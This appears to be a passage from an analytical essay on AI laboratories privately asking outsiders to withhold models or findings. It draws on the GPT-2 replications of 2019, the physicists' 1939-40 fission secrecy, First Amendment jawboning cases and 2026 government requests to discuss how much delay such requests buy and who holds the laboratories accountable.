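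The unilateralist's curse resembles the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. The most optimistic person decides for everyone, so harmful work can be published even if nobody is selfish or reckless and the estimates are right on average. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the harm from publishing is as large as the typical error in people's estimates, and four people are enough to raise the chance of publication to about 50%.

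The simplest remedy is to share evidence and reasons, as OpenAI did when it called Leahy. Bostrom and colleagues expect this to help only partly, because people may not know who else is in the same position, the evidence may itself be dangerous to share, and well-informed people still disagree. They also suggest people can correct for the curse on their own by publishing only when the benefits look clearly larger than the harms, and by setting a higher bar when more people could publish.

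An obvious objection is that much progress has come from people who ignored their peers. Bostrom and colleagues concede this and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most people with the same access presumably would not have. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, argues that loyalty, punishment and conformity already hold people back too much. A commenter added that the curse depends on everyone pursuing the same common good.

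That comment is a good reason for caution about GPT-2, because the people who published copies of it didn't all share OpenAI's aims. The arithmetic still works if *p* is the chance that a group publishes for any reason, but we can no longer conclude from it that publishing was a mistake.

### From chances to months

The formula above gives the chance that somebody publishes, but a laboratory also cares about when. Suppose each group publishes at a rate of *r* a year, so that a group with *r* = 0.2 would take five years on average. The chance that none of *n* groups has published after *t* years is e^(−*nrt*), and the average wait for the first publication is:

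1/(*nr*)

With ten groups and *r* = 0.2, the average wait is six months. If a laboratory persuades half of them never to publish, the wait doubles to a year. The table also gives the chance that no group publishes for nine months, roughly how long OpenAI took to release GPT-2 in full.

| Groups still willing to publish | Average wait | Chance that none publishes within nine months |
|---|---|---|
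| 10 | 6 months | 22% |
| 9 | 6.7 months | 26% |
| 5 | 1 year | 47% |
| 2 | 2.5 years | 74% |
| 1 | 5 years | 86% |

Persuading the first of the ten groups adds about three weeks to the average wait, while persuading the ninth adds two and a half years. A laboratory that persuades only a few groups therefore adds very little to the wait.

Persuasion probably achieves less delay than these numbers suggest, because real groups are not equally eager to publish. Suppose two of the ten publish at a rate of 0.6 a year and the other eight at 0.1. The average wait is still six months. Persuading all eight cautious groups lengthens it to ten months, while persuading just the two eager ones lengthens it to fifteen. But the cautious groups are the most likely to agree, and a laboratory cannot talk to groups it has never heard of.

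The rate also changes over time. Nobody can publish a model before building it, and later groups can build faster because they borrow earlier groups' code. Agreements can lapse too. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might produce an enormous explosion and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared Germany was working on a bomb, so he changed his mind and confided in colleagues in Britain.

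Finally, both formulas treat the groups as independent, although some companies copied OpenAI in 2019.

### The copies of GPT-2

Shevlane estimates that a malicious user could first have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2 about four to seven months after OpenAI's announcement. The range probably reflects uncertainty about what counts as similar and as available. The low end corresponds to Grover, the fake-news model that Zellers's team announced in late May 2019 and emailed to researchers who asked, and the high end to the model that Salesforce published in September.

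Zellers's team, from the University of Washington and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, started Grover in April and finished it within two months. Readers rated its propaganda-style articles as more trustworthy than those written by people. The team also built models to detect machine-written news and published those in every size. Zellers thought the detectors were a good enough defence for now.

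The team was still respecting OpenAI's limit on size, but its published code mattered more than the weights it withheld. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, adapted the code, which supplied much of what they needed to train a copy of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. They posted the copy's weights on 22 August, two days after OpenAI had released its 774-million-parameter version.

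Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* (2019) that the students had no experience with language models. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, that it was not hard to copy, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text. According to Shevlane, their copy was generally slightly worse at predicting text than the full GPT-2 but better than the 774-million-parameter version.

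The students estimated that the computing for one training run cost about $50,000. Their earlier figure of $500,000 covered ten attempts, of which the first turned out to be the best. Gokaslan later told Shevlane that someone willing to wait more than a month could have trained a model for under $10,000. He thought the barrier was too low for staged release to work.

In September, Salesforce released CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Its users could choose the kind of text they wanted, including posts in the style of a Reddit forum about conspiracy theories. Some researchers had doubted that people could misuse GPT-2 effectively because it was hard to steer, and CTRL was easier to steer. Zellers's team released the largest version of Grover the same month.

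OpenAI published the full GPT-2 on 5 November. Officially it was keeping to its schedule, but Cameron, the senior employee, admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

Persuading the students alone would have gained OpenAI a few weeks, because Salesforce and Zellers's team published large models in September. To gain about eleven weeks and keep models of this size off the internet until November, OpenAI would have had to persuade all three groups. It might have persuaded some of them, but it lost the chance to try because none of the groups discussed their releases with OpenAI's policy team beforehand.

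Leahy's decision to withhold his copy achieved even less delay. He had planned to publish on 1 July, about seven weeks before the students' copy became available, but his was too poor for its release to have given people a good copy any sooner.

Most of the four-to-seven-month delay therefore came from the time it took to build a model, and some came from companies following OpenAI's public example. Private persuasion may have contributed if one of the other groups OpenAI spoke to had a good copy and withheld it after the conversation. The releases also didn't follow the steady rate in the formula. Nobody outside OpenAI publicly released a full-size equivalent for six months, and then three groups did within about six weeks.

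### Google's computing power

Google helped supply the computing for all these copies. It lent chips to Leahy and the Brown students, and it helped with the computing for Grover and CTRL, according to the acknowledgments in the papers on both models.

Google had a commercial reason to help. Developers tailor the code for a large model to particular hardware, so people who build on that code tend to keep using the same chips. Gokaslan told Shevlane that "GPT-2 was really good marketing for their TPUs", Google's AI chips, because for a while TPUs were by far the easiest way to train such a model. NVIDIA then published code that made training easier on its own chips. According to Shevlane, the Google team gave Leahy more computing power after his posts attracted a lot of attention.

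The groups were therefore not as independent as the formulas assume. OpenAI might have gained more time by persuading Google to stop supporting copies of GPT-2 than by persuading any one of the groups, though Shevlane describes no such attempt. Even then the delay might have been short. The Brown students' first application to Google failed, and they got their chips through someone at the university who knew the head of Google's donation programme. Gokaslan said they also had a friend at a startup with spare Google credits. A change in the programme's policy might not have affected credits Google had already given out.

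Google reportedly asked the students to limit publicity, not to delay publication. Anyone who knew where to look could still download the model on the day they released it. The students nevertheless announced the replication in the title of their post, "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too".

### The physicists' secret

Physicists tried to arrange a similar silence in 1939, with much higher stakes. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the attempt from letters and interviews. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried for years about a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron strikes an atomic nucleus and releases more neutrons, which strike other nuclei. In January 1939 he heard that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. If each split released enough neutrons, someone might be able to build a bomb.

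Szilard first approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, about keeping fission research secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" In early February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that physicists might need to stop publishing, and that he would send a cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission research but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French team published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

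By then German troops had occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still disliked secrecy but had agreed to go along with the majority of his colleagues, and Columbia's papers were on hold. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

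Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but went along with it. The organisers also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers.

Joliot refused, and on 7 April his team sent the journal *Nature* an estimate that each split released between three and four neutrons. *Nature* printed it on 22 April. The Columbia group gave up and asked for its own papers to be published, so the agreements had delayed them by only a few weeks. The French estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany and Britain alerted their governments, and officially supported research began in both countries.

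The French had several reasons for refusing. Joliot believed in open science, and his team thought bombs were much further off than nuclear power. They were also afraid that a competitor would break the pact and take the credit, which could cost them funding. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics community were pushing the idea, and Weart suggests the French would have found it more plausible coming from Fermi or Bohr. They had also seen an American news report that wrongly suggested the crucial result was already public.

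So Joliot's team refused partly because it expected others to publish. The probabilities in the first formula don't account for this expectation. A laboratory that asks groups privately, one at a time, gives each little evidence that the others have agreed.

Secrecy worked better in 1940. Szilard withheld a paper of his own on reactors and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a finished thesis. Fermi and Anderson had also measured carbon's absorption of neutrons and found it very low, which meant that graphite, a form of carbon, could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually asked him to.

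It helped that few people had the information. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history, nearly all the chain-reaction work was at Columbia by June 1940.

Individual appeals still did not stop every paper. That June two physicists at Berkeley published a result that pointed towards plutonium because they had not seen the result's connection to fission. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then wrote to journal editors and proposed that they send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what American journals published on the subject.

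Breit asked people who could stop a paper, whereas Szilard in 1939 had needed every laboratory to cooperate. The timing also helped because France was falling to the German army and physicists who had opposed secrecy were changing their minds. But when prominent American physicists stopped publishing in the journals, Soviet scientists noticed and concluded that the United States had a nuclear programme.

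### Whether the graphite secret mattered

In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured neutron absorption in graphite and concluded that carbon was unsuitable as a moderator. The German project chose heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might have redirected the German project and conceivably changed the course of the war.

In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute the usual story of Bothe's mistake, in which withholding one number had an extraordinary effect. They recalculated the wartime measurements and found that the Americans and the Germans had both used a wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. The more important difference was in the purity of the graphite. Bothe's samples had impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron,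 which absorbs neutrons very strongly, while the American samples had between 1.4 and 3.4 parts per million.

American manufacturers could make purer graphite because they had exceptionally pure petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining. Germany imported American coke until the supply stopped in January 1940. Park and colleagues therefore think Bothe was right about the graphite Germany could get.

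The Germans would have learned from Fermi's figure that purer graphite could work, but they would still have had to obtain some. They might have looked harder for it, and a Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that the company could have supplied a small quantity in 1940. Katja Grace concludes in a historical study, summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), that Szilard's efforts as a whole probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have made much difference because the project was far behind for other reasons.

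### Whether the GPT-2 delay was useful

A delay is useful if people do something with the time or if circumstances change before it ends. Delaying a German reactor in 1940 could have mattered a great deal because of the war. Nothing comparable was due to happen in 2019, so the value of the GPT-2 delay depends on what researchers learned from it.

OpenAI and its partners did learn something about GPT-2 during the delay. Partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of the model. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. By this measure, the full version, which OpenAI withheld from August to November, was barely more convincing than the 774-million-parameter version it had already published. Another partner, at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists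 could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full version's output, but did not consider the detector accurate enough to use alone.

Five years after the decision, Clark (2024) wrote in *Import AI 375* that all the misuses OpenAI had predicted did happen, but mostly much later and with much better models. He thought they had been less significant than OpenAI expected. They became common once products like ChatGPT made the technology very easy to use, and the most disruptive use was probably producing low-grade text to make money online, which OpenAI had not listed. The months of delay gained in 2019 had ended long before then.

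Clark also suspects that slow release encouraged people to build copies, such as Grover, the Brown students' model and CTRL. He thinks fewer groups would have bothered if OpenAI had published GPT-2, because fewer would have wanted to "prove us wrong". The students' post supports this explanation, since it presents their copy as a test of OpenAI's strategy. Grover and CTRL fit less well, because Zellers wanted to study defences against fake news and Salesforce was working on control over the text. Google also had a separate motive, which was to promote its chips.

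Even if Clark is right, the policy did not make GPT-2 available any sooner. If OpenAI had published everything in February, malicious users would have had the full model that day. The backlash could be more harmful with later models, because people who build one copy gain skills and code they can use for the next. Leahy, for example, went on to help found EleutherAI and replicate larger models.

### What persuasion could achieve in 2026

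Falling costs limit how long a silence can last, because more groups can afford to build a copy, so *n* grows and the expected wait shrinks. Clark put the cost of training GPT-2 at about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024, a 200-fold drop, or a halving roughly every eight months. Willison's figure from the same month in 2024 was $20. At these prices, asking individual groups to withhold a model of GPT-2's class would be pointless. If the $5 million cost of GPT-3's computing fell at Clark's rate, it would be $25,000 after five years, about what an individual might spend on a car.

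Copying a model may also no longer require one large donor of computing power. Import AI, Clark's newsletter, reported in 2025 that the startup Prime Intellect had begun decentralised training of a model with 32 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as GPT-2. The first model it trained this way, released the previous August, had one billion. If this method keeps improving, persuading a single supplier of computing power will delay a copy less than it might have in 2019.

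Private persuasion is more promising for the most powerful models, because far fewer groups can build them and so each agreement matters more. But some of those groups have a policy of publishing weights, and the delay can last only until one that refuses to withhold them releases a comparable model. Suppose such a developer will match a laboratory's new model in six months and can't be persuaded not to publish. Then persuading every other group gains the laboratory at most six months, and nothing if the others would have taken longer than that anyway.

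Private requests are more promising when the laboratory needs only a short delay. In 2026 Anthropic took about two months to go from a restricted preview of Mythos to a public version with safeguards. With the made-up rates used above, ten groups would have a 72% chance of all staying silent for two months, and persuading five of them would raise that chance to 85%. Outsiders also give up less if they agree to wait only until a fixed date, particularly if they can still prove that they were first. Breit offered physicists something similar in 1940, when he told them he expected to publish their papers eventually, with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit.

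## Who answers for a private request

A laboratory that persuades an outsider to withhold a model or finding may be giving bad advice. The model may be harmless, or other people may need the finding to protect themselves. In such cases, someone should be able to ask the laboratory's staff why they made the request, and act if the answer is poor. Critics who call these requests unaccountable mean that nobody is able to do this.

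### What accountability requires

People use the word "accountability" for almost anything good about an institution. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article about the European Union, compares the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum (a person or a body). The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

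The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as having to explain yourself in front of television cameras. They don't have to happen, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. Bovens does not count openness as accountability either, because an organisation can publish everything it does without any particular body having to examine it.

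Suppose the head of policy at a laboratory phones a doctoral student and persuades her not to publish a paper about a flaw. It's not obvious whether the employee or the company made the request. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and lists four ways around it: a forum can hold responsible the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member, or each individual for what they did. Individual responsibility is fairly practical for a phone call, since few people take part. But the employee could say she was following company policy, and the company could say she acted on her own. A laboratory could prevent this by naming one person who answers for all such requests.

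The duty to explain is missing. The employee gives the student reasons as part of making the request, but nobody has to return a year later and tell her whether the danger was real. Bovens treats accountability as something that happens after a decision, and classes earlier discussion as consultation, which may improve the decision without making anyone answer for it.

OpenAI came closest to doing this in November 2019, when it published a report on what it had learned from GPT-2's staged release. Bovens accepts that an organisation can impose a duty on itself, as companies do when they volunteer for an audit. But OpenAI addressed its report to the general public, and no particular body had the job of judging it. The report also said much more about OpenAI's decisions on its own model than about its conversations with people who had copied the model.

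### Who could do the questioning

A company's board can question and dismiss its chief executive. Directors sometimes hear about plans to influence outsiders, as OpenAI's did in 2022 when Altman emailed them about a release meant to discourage competitors. But they are unlikely to hear about a phone call to a student. If they did, they might not object to a request that helped the company but harmed the student, because looking after the company is a large part of their job.

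Courts are better at imposing consequences, but they need a law to apply. A polite request doesn't break one, though a threat might. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), publishers sued a state commission for pressing a distributor to stop selling their books. The Court noted in a footnote that if a private party had done this, the publishers could have claimed unlawful interference with their business. A startup might be able to make a similar claim against a laboratory that frightened its cloud provider into dropping it.

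Someone also has to want to sue. According to the same footnote, a distributor who loses a few titles probably won't think them worth a lawsuit, while the publisher has much more at stake. A student who gives up one release is in the distributor's position. The people who would have used her model may have lost more in total, but they don't know it exists.

Regulators can demand documents and impose fines, but they work from rules, and no rule obviously covers asking a researcher to wait. Competition authorities might investigate if a laboratory and a rival startup agreed to keep a product off the market, but they would examine the harm to competition and might never consider whether the safety advice was sound. Disciplinary tribunals judge whether individual doctors met professional standards, but AI researchers do not need a licence that a tribunal could revoke.

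Bovens counts journalists as a possible forum for accountability, and the press has worked best so far. Bubeck publicly explained himself and apologized after Buckmaster published his account of their calls. But journalists can't make anyone answer, and they can ask only about requests they have heard of.

The person asked always knows about the request. Leahy questioned OpenAI's staff for an hour and remained free to publish, which gave him power over the outcome. But he could not check most of what they told him about misuse, and an outsider who depends on the laboratory may not want to challenge its claims. The outsider also bears only part of the harm from bad advice. If she withholds a useful finding because an employee exaggerated its danger, most of the loss falls on people who were not on the call.

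### Why the known cases mislead

Everyone else can question a request only if they know about it, and successful requests are the hardest to discover. When a group agrees to withhold a model, the public sees no more than if the group had never built it. A refused request is easier to discover because the group releases the model and may complain publicly about being asked to withhold it.

This makes it impossible to estimate how often laboratories make requests, or how often they succeed, by counting known cases. Suppose laboratories make *N* requests and outsiders agree to a fraction *s* of them. The public learns of a fraction *a* of the agreements and a fraction *b* of the refusals. Then:

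- known agreements = *N* × *s* × *a*
- known refusals = *N* × (1 − *s*) × *b*

We can count the agreements and refusals that became public, but we don't know how many of each there were or what share of each became public. Suppose the public knows of two agreements and ten refusals. If one in 40 agreements and half of the refusals became public, laboratories would have made 100 requests and succeeded with 80. If half of each became public, they would have made only 24 requests and succeeded with four. The same public record is therefore consistent with a success rate of 80% or 17%.

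The real record is smaller than this and probably just as skewed. People know about Leahy because he announced his plans before anyone tried to change them. Buckmaster refused what OpenAI proposed, and his position as a professor let him say so publicly. Uzonyi wrote about not having OpenAI's approval to publish. Carlini and colleagues are an exception because they agreed to leave out a number and told their readers they had. Critics should worry most about cases like a student who quietly agreed because she hoped for a job at the laboratory, but she would be among the least likely to speak up.

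So the shortage of known cases is not good evidence of how common private requests are, and it doesn't justify critics in assuming the worst.

Legal scholars have the same difficulty with "jawboning", in which officials informally press private companies to do something. Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, says that informal pressure is much easier to hide than formal action, so it is hard to say anything definitive about its scale. Lakier still concludes that officials use it often and increasingly aggressively. However, Lakier can draw on decades of lawsuits, and there is no comparable body of evidence about laboratories.

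### Reasons to keep a request secret

Laboratories may have good reasons for not announcing their requests. If a company revealed that it had asked a startup to withhold a method of attacking power stations, readers would learn that the method existed and which startup's computers to break into to get it. Even silence can reveal information, as it did when Soviet scientists noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing.

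Publicity could also hurt the outsider. A student may not want future employers to know that she nearly published something dangerous, or that her model turned out to be poor. People find it easier to change their minds in private, and some might refuse to talk to a laboratory if they expected the conversation to become public. The laboratory also has secrets to protect, and OpenAI gave this as one reason its conversations about GPT-2 were difficult.

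These are good arguments for withholding names and technical details, and for delaying disclosure, but much weaker ones for never admitting that a request took place. A laboratory could report once a year how many outsiders it had asked to hold something back, its general reasons, and how many had agreed. Learning that it had made seven requests, four of them about unfixed software flaws, would not help an attacker much. The laboratory could add details after the danger had passed, if the outsider consented.

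A summary like this could still reveal too much if only two or three groups in the world could build the model. The laboratory would then have to use broader categories or wait longer. Some dangers, such as a method for making a virus more deadly, never pass, and for those the public might only ever see the total. Even a good summary would provide openness without accountability, in Bovens's terms, until somebody could question the laboratory about it.

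### When officials do the asking

Governments also ask people privately not to publish things, and American courts have been deciding for more than sixty years when such requests become censorship. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from restricting free speech, but officials can try to get around it by pressuring someone instead of passing a law.

In the *Bantam Books* case, Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from indecent publications. The commission sent a book distributor, Max Silverstein & Sons, at least 35 notices listing "objectionable" titles, including the novel *Peyton Place*. The notices typically asked for the firm's "cooperation" and mentioned the commission's duty to recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask how the firm had responded. The firm stopped selling the books and returned unsold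 copies to the publishers.

Rhode Island argued that the commission was only giving advice, since no law required the distributor to follow it. The U.S. Supreme Court held instead that the distributor had not complied voluntarily and that the commission was running a system of informal censorship. It objected particularly that publishers received no notice before the commission listed their books, had no hearing, and could not get a judge to review the decision. The Court did not rule out private conversations in which officials genuinely try to help a distributor obey the law.

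The Court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York department that regulates insurers. According to the opinion (FindLaw, 2024), the gun-rights group alleged that Vullo met privately with executives of the insurer Lloyd's after a school shooting in 2018 and told them her department would be less interested in some unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The justices unanimously allowed the lawsuit to continue. They said an official may criticise a group forcefully and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not use the power of the state to punish or suppress its speech.

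The Court thought Vullo's alleged offer was coercive whether one called it a threat or an inducement. By the baseline test, it was an inducement if she would have pursued the violations anyway, and a threat if she would otherwise have ignored them. A regulator who controls the baseline can present a threat as an inducement, or the reverse, so it makes sense for the law to forbid both.

Lakier reads *Vullo* as a categorical rule that officials may never use threats or promises to get around the First Amendment, however small the threat and whether or not it works. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) is more cautious, emphasising that the Court said it was breaking no new ground and that judges still have to look at the facts of each case. Judges commonly consider the official's wording and tone, the official's regulatory authority, whether the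 recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. Lakier acknowledges that lower courts may miss the decision's significance, and thinks courts alone cannot control jawboning because many targets will never sue. According to the Standing for Freedom Center, an advocacy group, after the Supreme Court ruled against Vullo, an appeals court held that she had qualified immunity, which protects officials from some claims for damages.

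A month after *Vullo*, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which two states and five social media users accused dozens of federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. Six of the nine justices rejected the case because the plaintiffs had not shown that the officials were likely to harm them in the future. They did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone. The platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts, and had started removing the plaintiffs' COVID-19 posts before the communications the plaintiffs complained about.

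The digital-rights group EFF notes that the factual record in *Murthy* was more than 26,000 pages long, but the plaintiffs mostly could not connect a particular request to a particular removal. Someone trying to prove why NVIDIA or Microsoft withheld a model would have the same problem and far fewer documents. The Court also refused to let people sue merely because they wanted to read what someone else had posted. They needed a specific connection to the speaker, which the unknown potential users of an unreleased model would struggle to show.

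The government settled the social media case in March 2026. According to the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, the settlement bars the Surgeon General and two federal agencies from threatening to punish five named platforms unless they suppress posts. Officials may still give the platforms information to use as they wish. Clark told Leahy that OpenAI was doing roughly the same thing.

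These limits do not apply to a laboratory acting on its own. In a 2019 case about a public-access television channel, the Supreme Court held five to four that the Free Speech Clause restricts only governments, according to Constitutional Law Reporter (2019). Exceptions include private organisations that act on the government's behalf, according to the legal journalist Howe. A startup threatened by a laboratory might therefore have a constitutional claim if officials had recruited the laboratory to make the threat, but would otherwise have to rely on ordinary private law.

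Governments can fine and imprison people, which is a good reason to treat them more strictly than companies. But a student who studies one company's model may have more to fear from that company than from most government departments.

### The White House requests of 2026

In 2026 the laboratories themselves received private requests to hold back. That spring the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report discussed in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials seemed to worry that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong people, and they also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. The second worry concerned the government's own access, so the request mixed public safety with self-interest, much as a laboratory's might.

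Transformer pointed out that the White House had no specific legal authority to block the expansion and no fixed threshold for stepping in. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but that might have damaged an already difficult relationship. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

The June request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 went further. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* reports that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview. The request came from two White House offices, one that deals with cybersecurity and one that deals with science policy. A source told Axios that the government had intervened because the model's abilities were similar to Mythos's. Altman wrote that OpenAI had told the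 government this arrangement was not its "preferred long term model", and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI was responding to persuasion or pressure. Nobody has reported an explicit threat, but about two weeks earlier a Commerce Department directive had led Anthropic to withdraw two models, so officials had little need to state what they could do. However, the source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before that directive. OpenAI may also have seen a benefit in agreeing. The Next Web observed that the company would be harder to blame if something went wrong with a release in which the government had taken part.

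The First Amendment cases might not help a laboratory that wanted to refuse. Courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech, and the officials cited security, whereas Vullo allegedly wanted to punish a group for its opinions. The four questions judges ask are still useful. The officials' authority suggests pressure, but nobody can answer the questions about tone and consequences without the officials' actual words. OpenAI did not publish the terms, and the public account comes mainly from Altman's message to staff and unnamed sources.

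Altman told his staff on a Wednesday, and The Information had published the news by Thursday. A large company has many employees who might talk to a reporter, but a student who gets a phone call may be the only person on her side who knows about it.

### The unpublished framework

The Trump administration tried to replace these improvised requests with a standard procedure. In June the president signed an executive order telling agencies to set up voluntary testing of new models before release. By early August the White House had finished a framework for the tests but refused to publish it. Only the leaders of a few frontier companies had seen it, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work*.

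According to the leaked details, the framework covered models with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and national security risks but did not clearly define either. Companies were to share a model with the government only when it was nearly ready for public release, and their own employees then had to stop using it. John Schulman, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, pointed out that companies might respond by using earlier, less safe versions internally. He could make this useful criticism only because part of the framework had leaked.

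Supporters and opponents of AI regulation both objected to the secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that the government might have good reason to classify the tests, but saw none for hiding how the programme works. The same distinction applies to a laboratory's private requests. A technical detail may need protection, but the procedure for asking rarely does. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that rules can restrain AI companies only if people outside the companies know the rules. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House in September, asking it to release the framework. They warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government.

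Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argued that secrecy would remain the default as long as the White House held the power to regulate AI. Transformer concluded that Congress should take over. Congress has its own power to demand explanations, which the critics lacked. A group of Democratic senators had asked to see the framework, and the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, had requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. The government must give a legal reason for refusing such a request, and the requester can challenge that reason in court. The Act does not cover private companies, so nobody can use it to ask OpenAI for its emails to a student.

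## Whether laboratories have the right to ask

Whether a laboratory has the right to influence an outsider's decision is a question of legitimacy, which is separate from accountability, or who can question the laboratory afterwards. A laboratory could explain all its private requests to a strict, well-informed body and still have had no right to make them.

### Legitimacy, good results and legality

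Buchanan and Keohane (2006), writing about bodies like the World Trade Organization in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, define a legitimate institution as one that has the right to rule, meaning to issue rules and try to secure compliance by attaching costs to disobedience or benefits to obedience. They distinguish this from legitimacy in the sociological sense, which an institution has when people widely believe it has the right to rule. In 2019, AI21 Labs disagreed with OpenAI's staff about the risk but followed OpenAI's release schedule out of respect for them. OpenAI therefore had some legitimacy in the sociological sense, but that doesn't settle whether AI21 was right to defer.

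Good results don't create a right to rule either. Suppose the lights fail at a busy junction and a passer-by starts directing traffic. Drivers have good reason to stop when she raises her hand, because she can probably see something they can't. But a driver who can see that the road is clear has no duty to stop for her. Drivers should stop for a police officer, though, even if they think the signal is pointless. Buchanan and Keohane call this a content-independent reason, meaning a reason to follow a rule whatever you think of it. A laboratory that judges danger well is like the passer-by, so outsiders have good reason to heed its requests but no duty to comply when they can see that release is safe.

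Most polite requests are legal, but plenty of legal conduct is still wrong. Buchanan and Keohane reject the view that an international institution is legitimate just because states lawfully created it, since many of those states abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. They also don't think an institution must be fully just to be legitimate, because people disagree so much about justice that hardly any institution would get enough support to work under that standard.

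Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, distinguishes input legitimacy, which policies gain when they respond to what the governed want, as expressed through participation, from output legitimacy, which they gain by solving problems the governed share. Scharpf thinks neither kind of democratic legitimacy can fully make up for a lack of the other. He also argues that a policy needs stronger justification when it cuts into interests people care about deeply. By this reasoning, a laboratory needs little justification to ask a student to wait a week while it fixes a flaw, but a lot to ask a startup to abandon its only product.

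To justify a request, laboratories can appeal to results but rarely to participation. What they need to justify, however, depends on what they claim. *Political legitimacy without a claim* (Reglitz, 2015) distinguishes two questions about legitimacy, whether an authority is permitted to issue instructions and whether people have decisive moral reasons to comply. A laboratory could be permitted to ask even if the outsider has no duty to agree.

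### The case against asking

The argument against private requests has four premises:

1. Decisions about publishing powerful models and findings affect many people besides the laboratory and the outsider.
2. Those people have no say in a private conversation.
3. The laboratory often gains when outsiders withhold their work.
4. Nobody who stands to gain from a decision should privately steer it when the other people it affects have no say.

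If all four are true, laboratories should not privately steer outsiders' decisions about publishing.

The decision to withhold or publish a model affects other people. If a student withholds a model, researchers lose a chance to study it, and people who might have built products on it have to find something else. If she publishes it, strangers may face the spam or fraud it makes easier.

Critics are right that the public has no say when a laboratory persuades the student to withhold her model, but the public has no say when she chooses to publish it either, so this alone doesn't show that laboratories have no right to ask. Critics can reply that publication at least lets people see the model and object to it, while people may never know about a model that was withheld. This difference matters, although an objection comes too late once people have downloaded the weights.

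It's also unclear how the people affected could have a proper say. Scharpf points out that majority rule is justified only within a political community, and the people whom an AI model might affect live all over the world. Buchanan and Keohane see no global public that could vote on such things. They ask institutions instead to justify their controversial policies publicly and to give critics the information they need to respond. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, calls this kind of legitimacy "throughput" and adds it to Scharpf's input and output legitimacy. It covers how accountable, transparent and open to consultation a decision process is.

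A company can claim to have consulted society when it has done little consultation. When Salesforce published its large language model in 2019, it wrote in its paper that experts at the Partnership on AI had reviewed the release beforehand, drawing on processes that incorporated "a broad set of values from across society". Shevlane found that Salesforce had spoken only to the Partnership's staff, not to its member organisations. The staff gave Salesforce a list of questions to think about, did not recommend releasing the model, and received confidentiality agreements to sign. Salesforce kept its answers confidential. A laboratory could consult just as little before asking someone to withhold a model.

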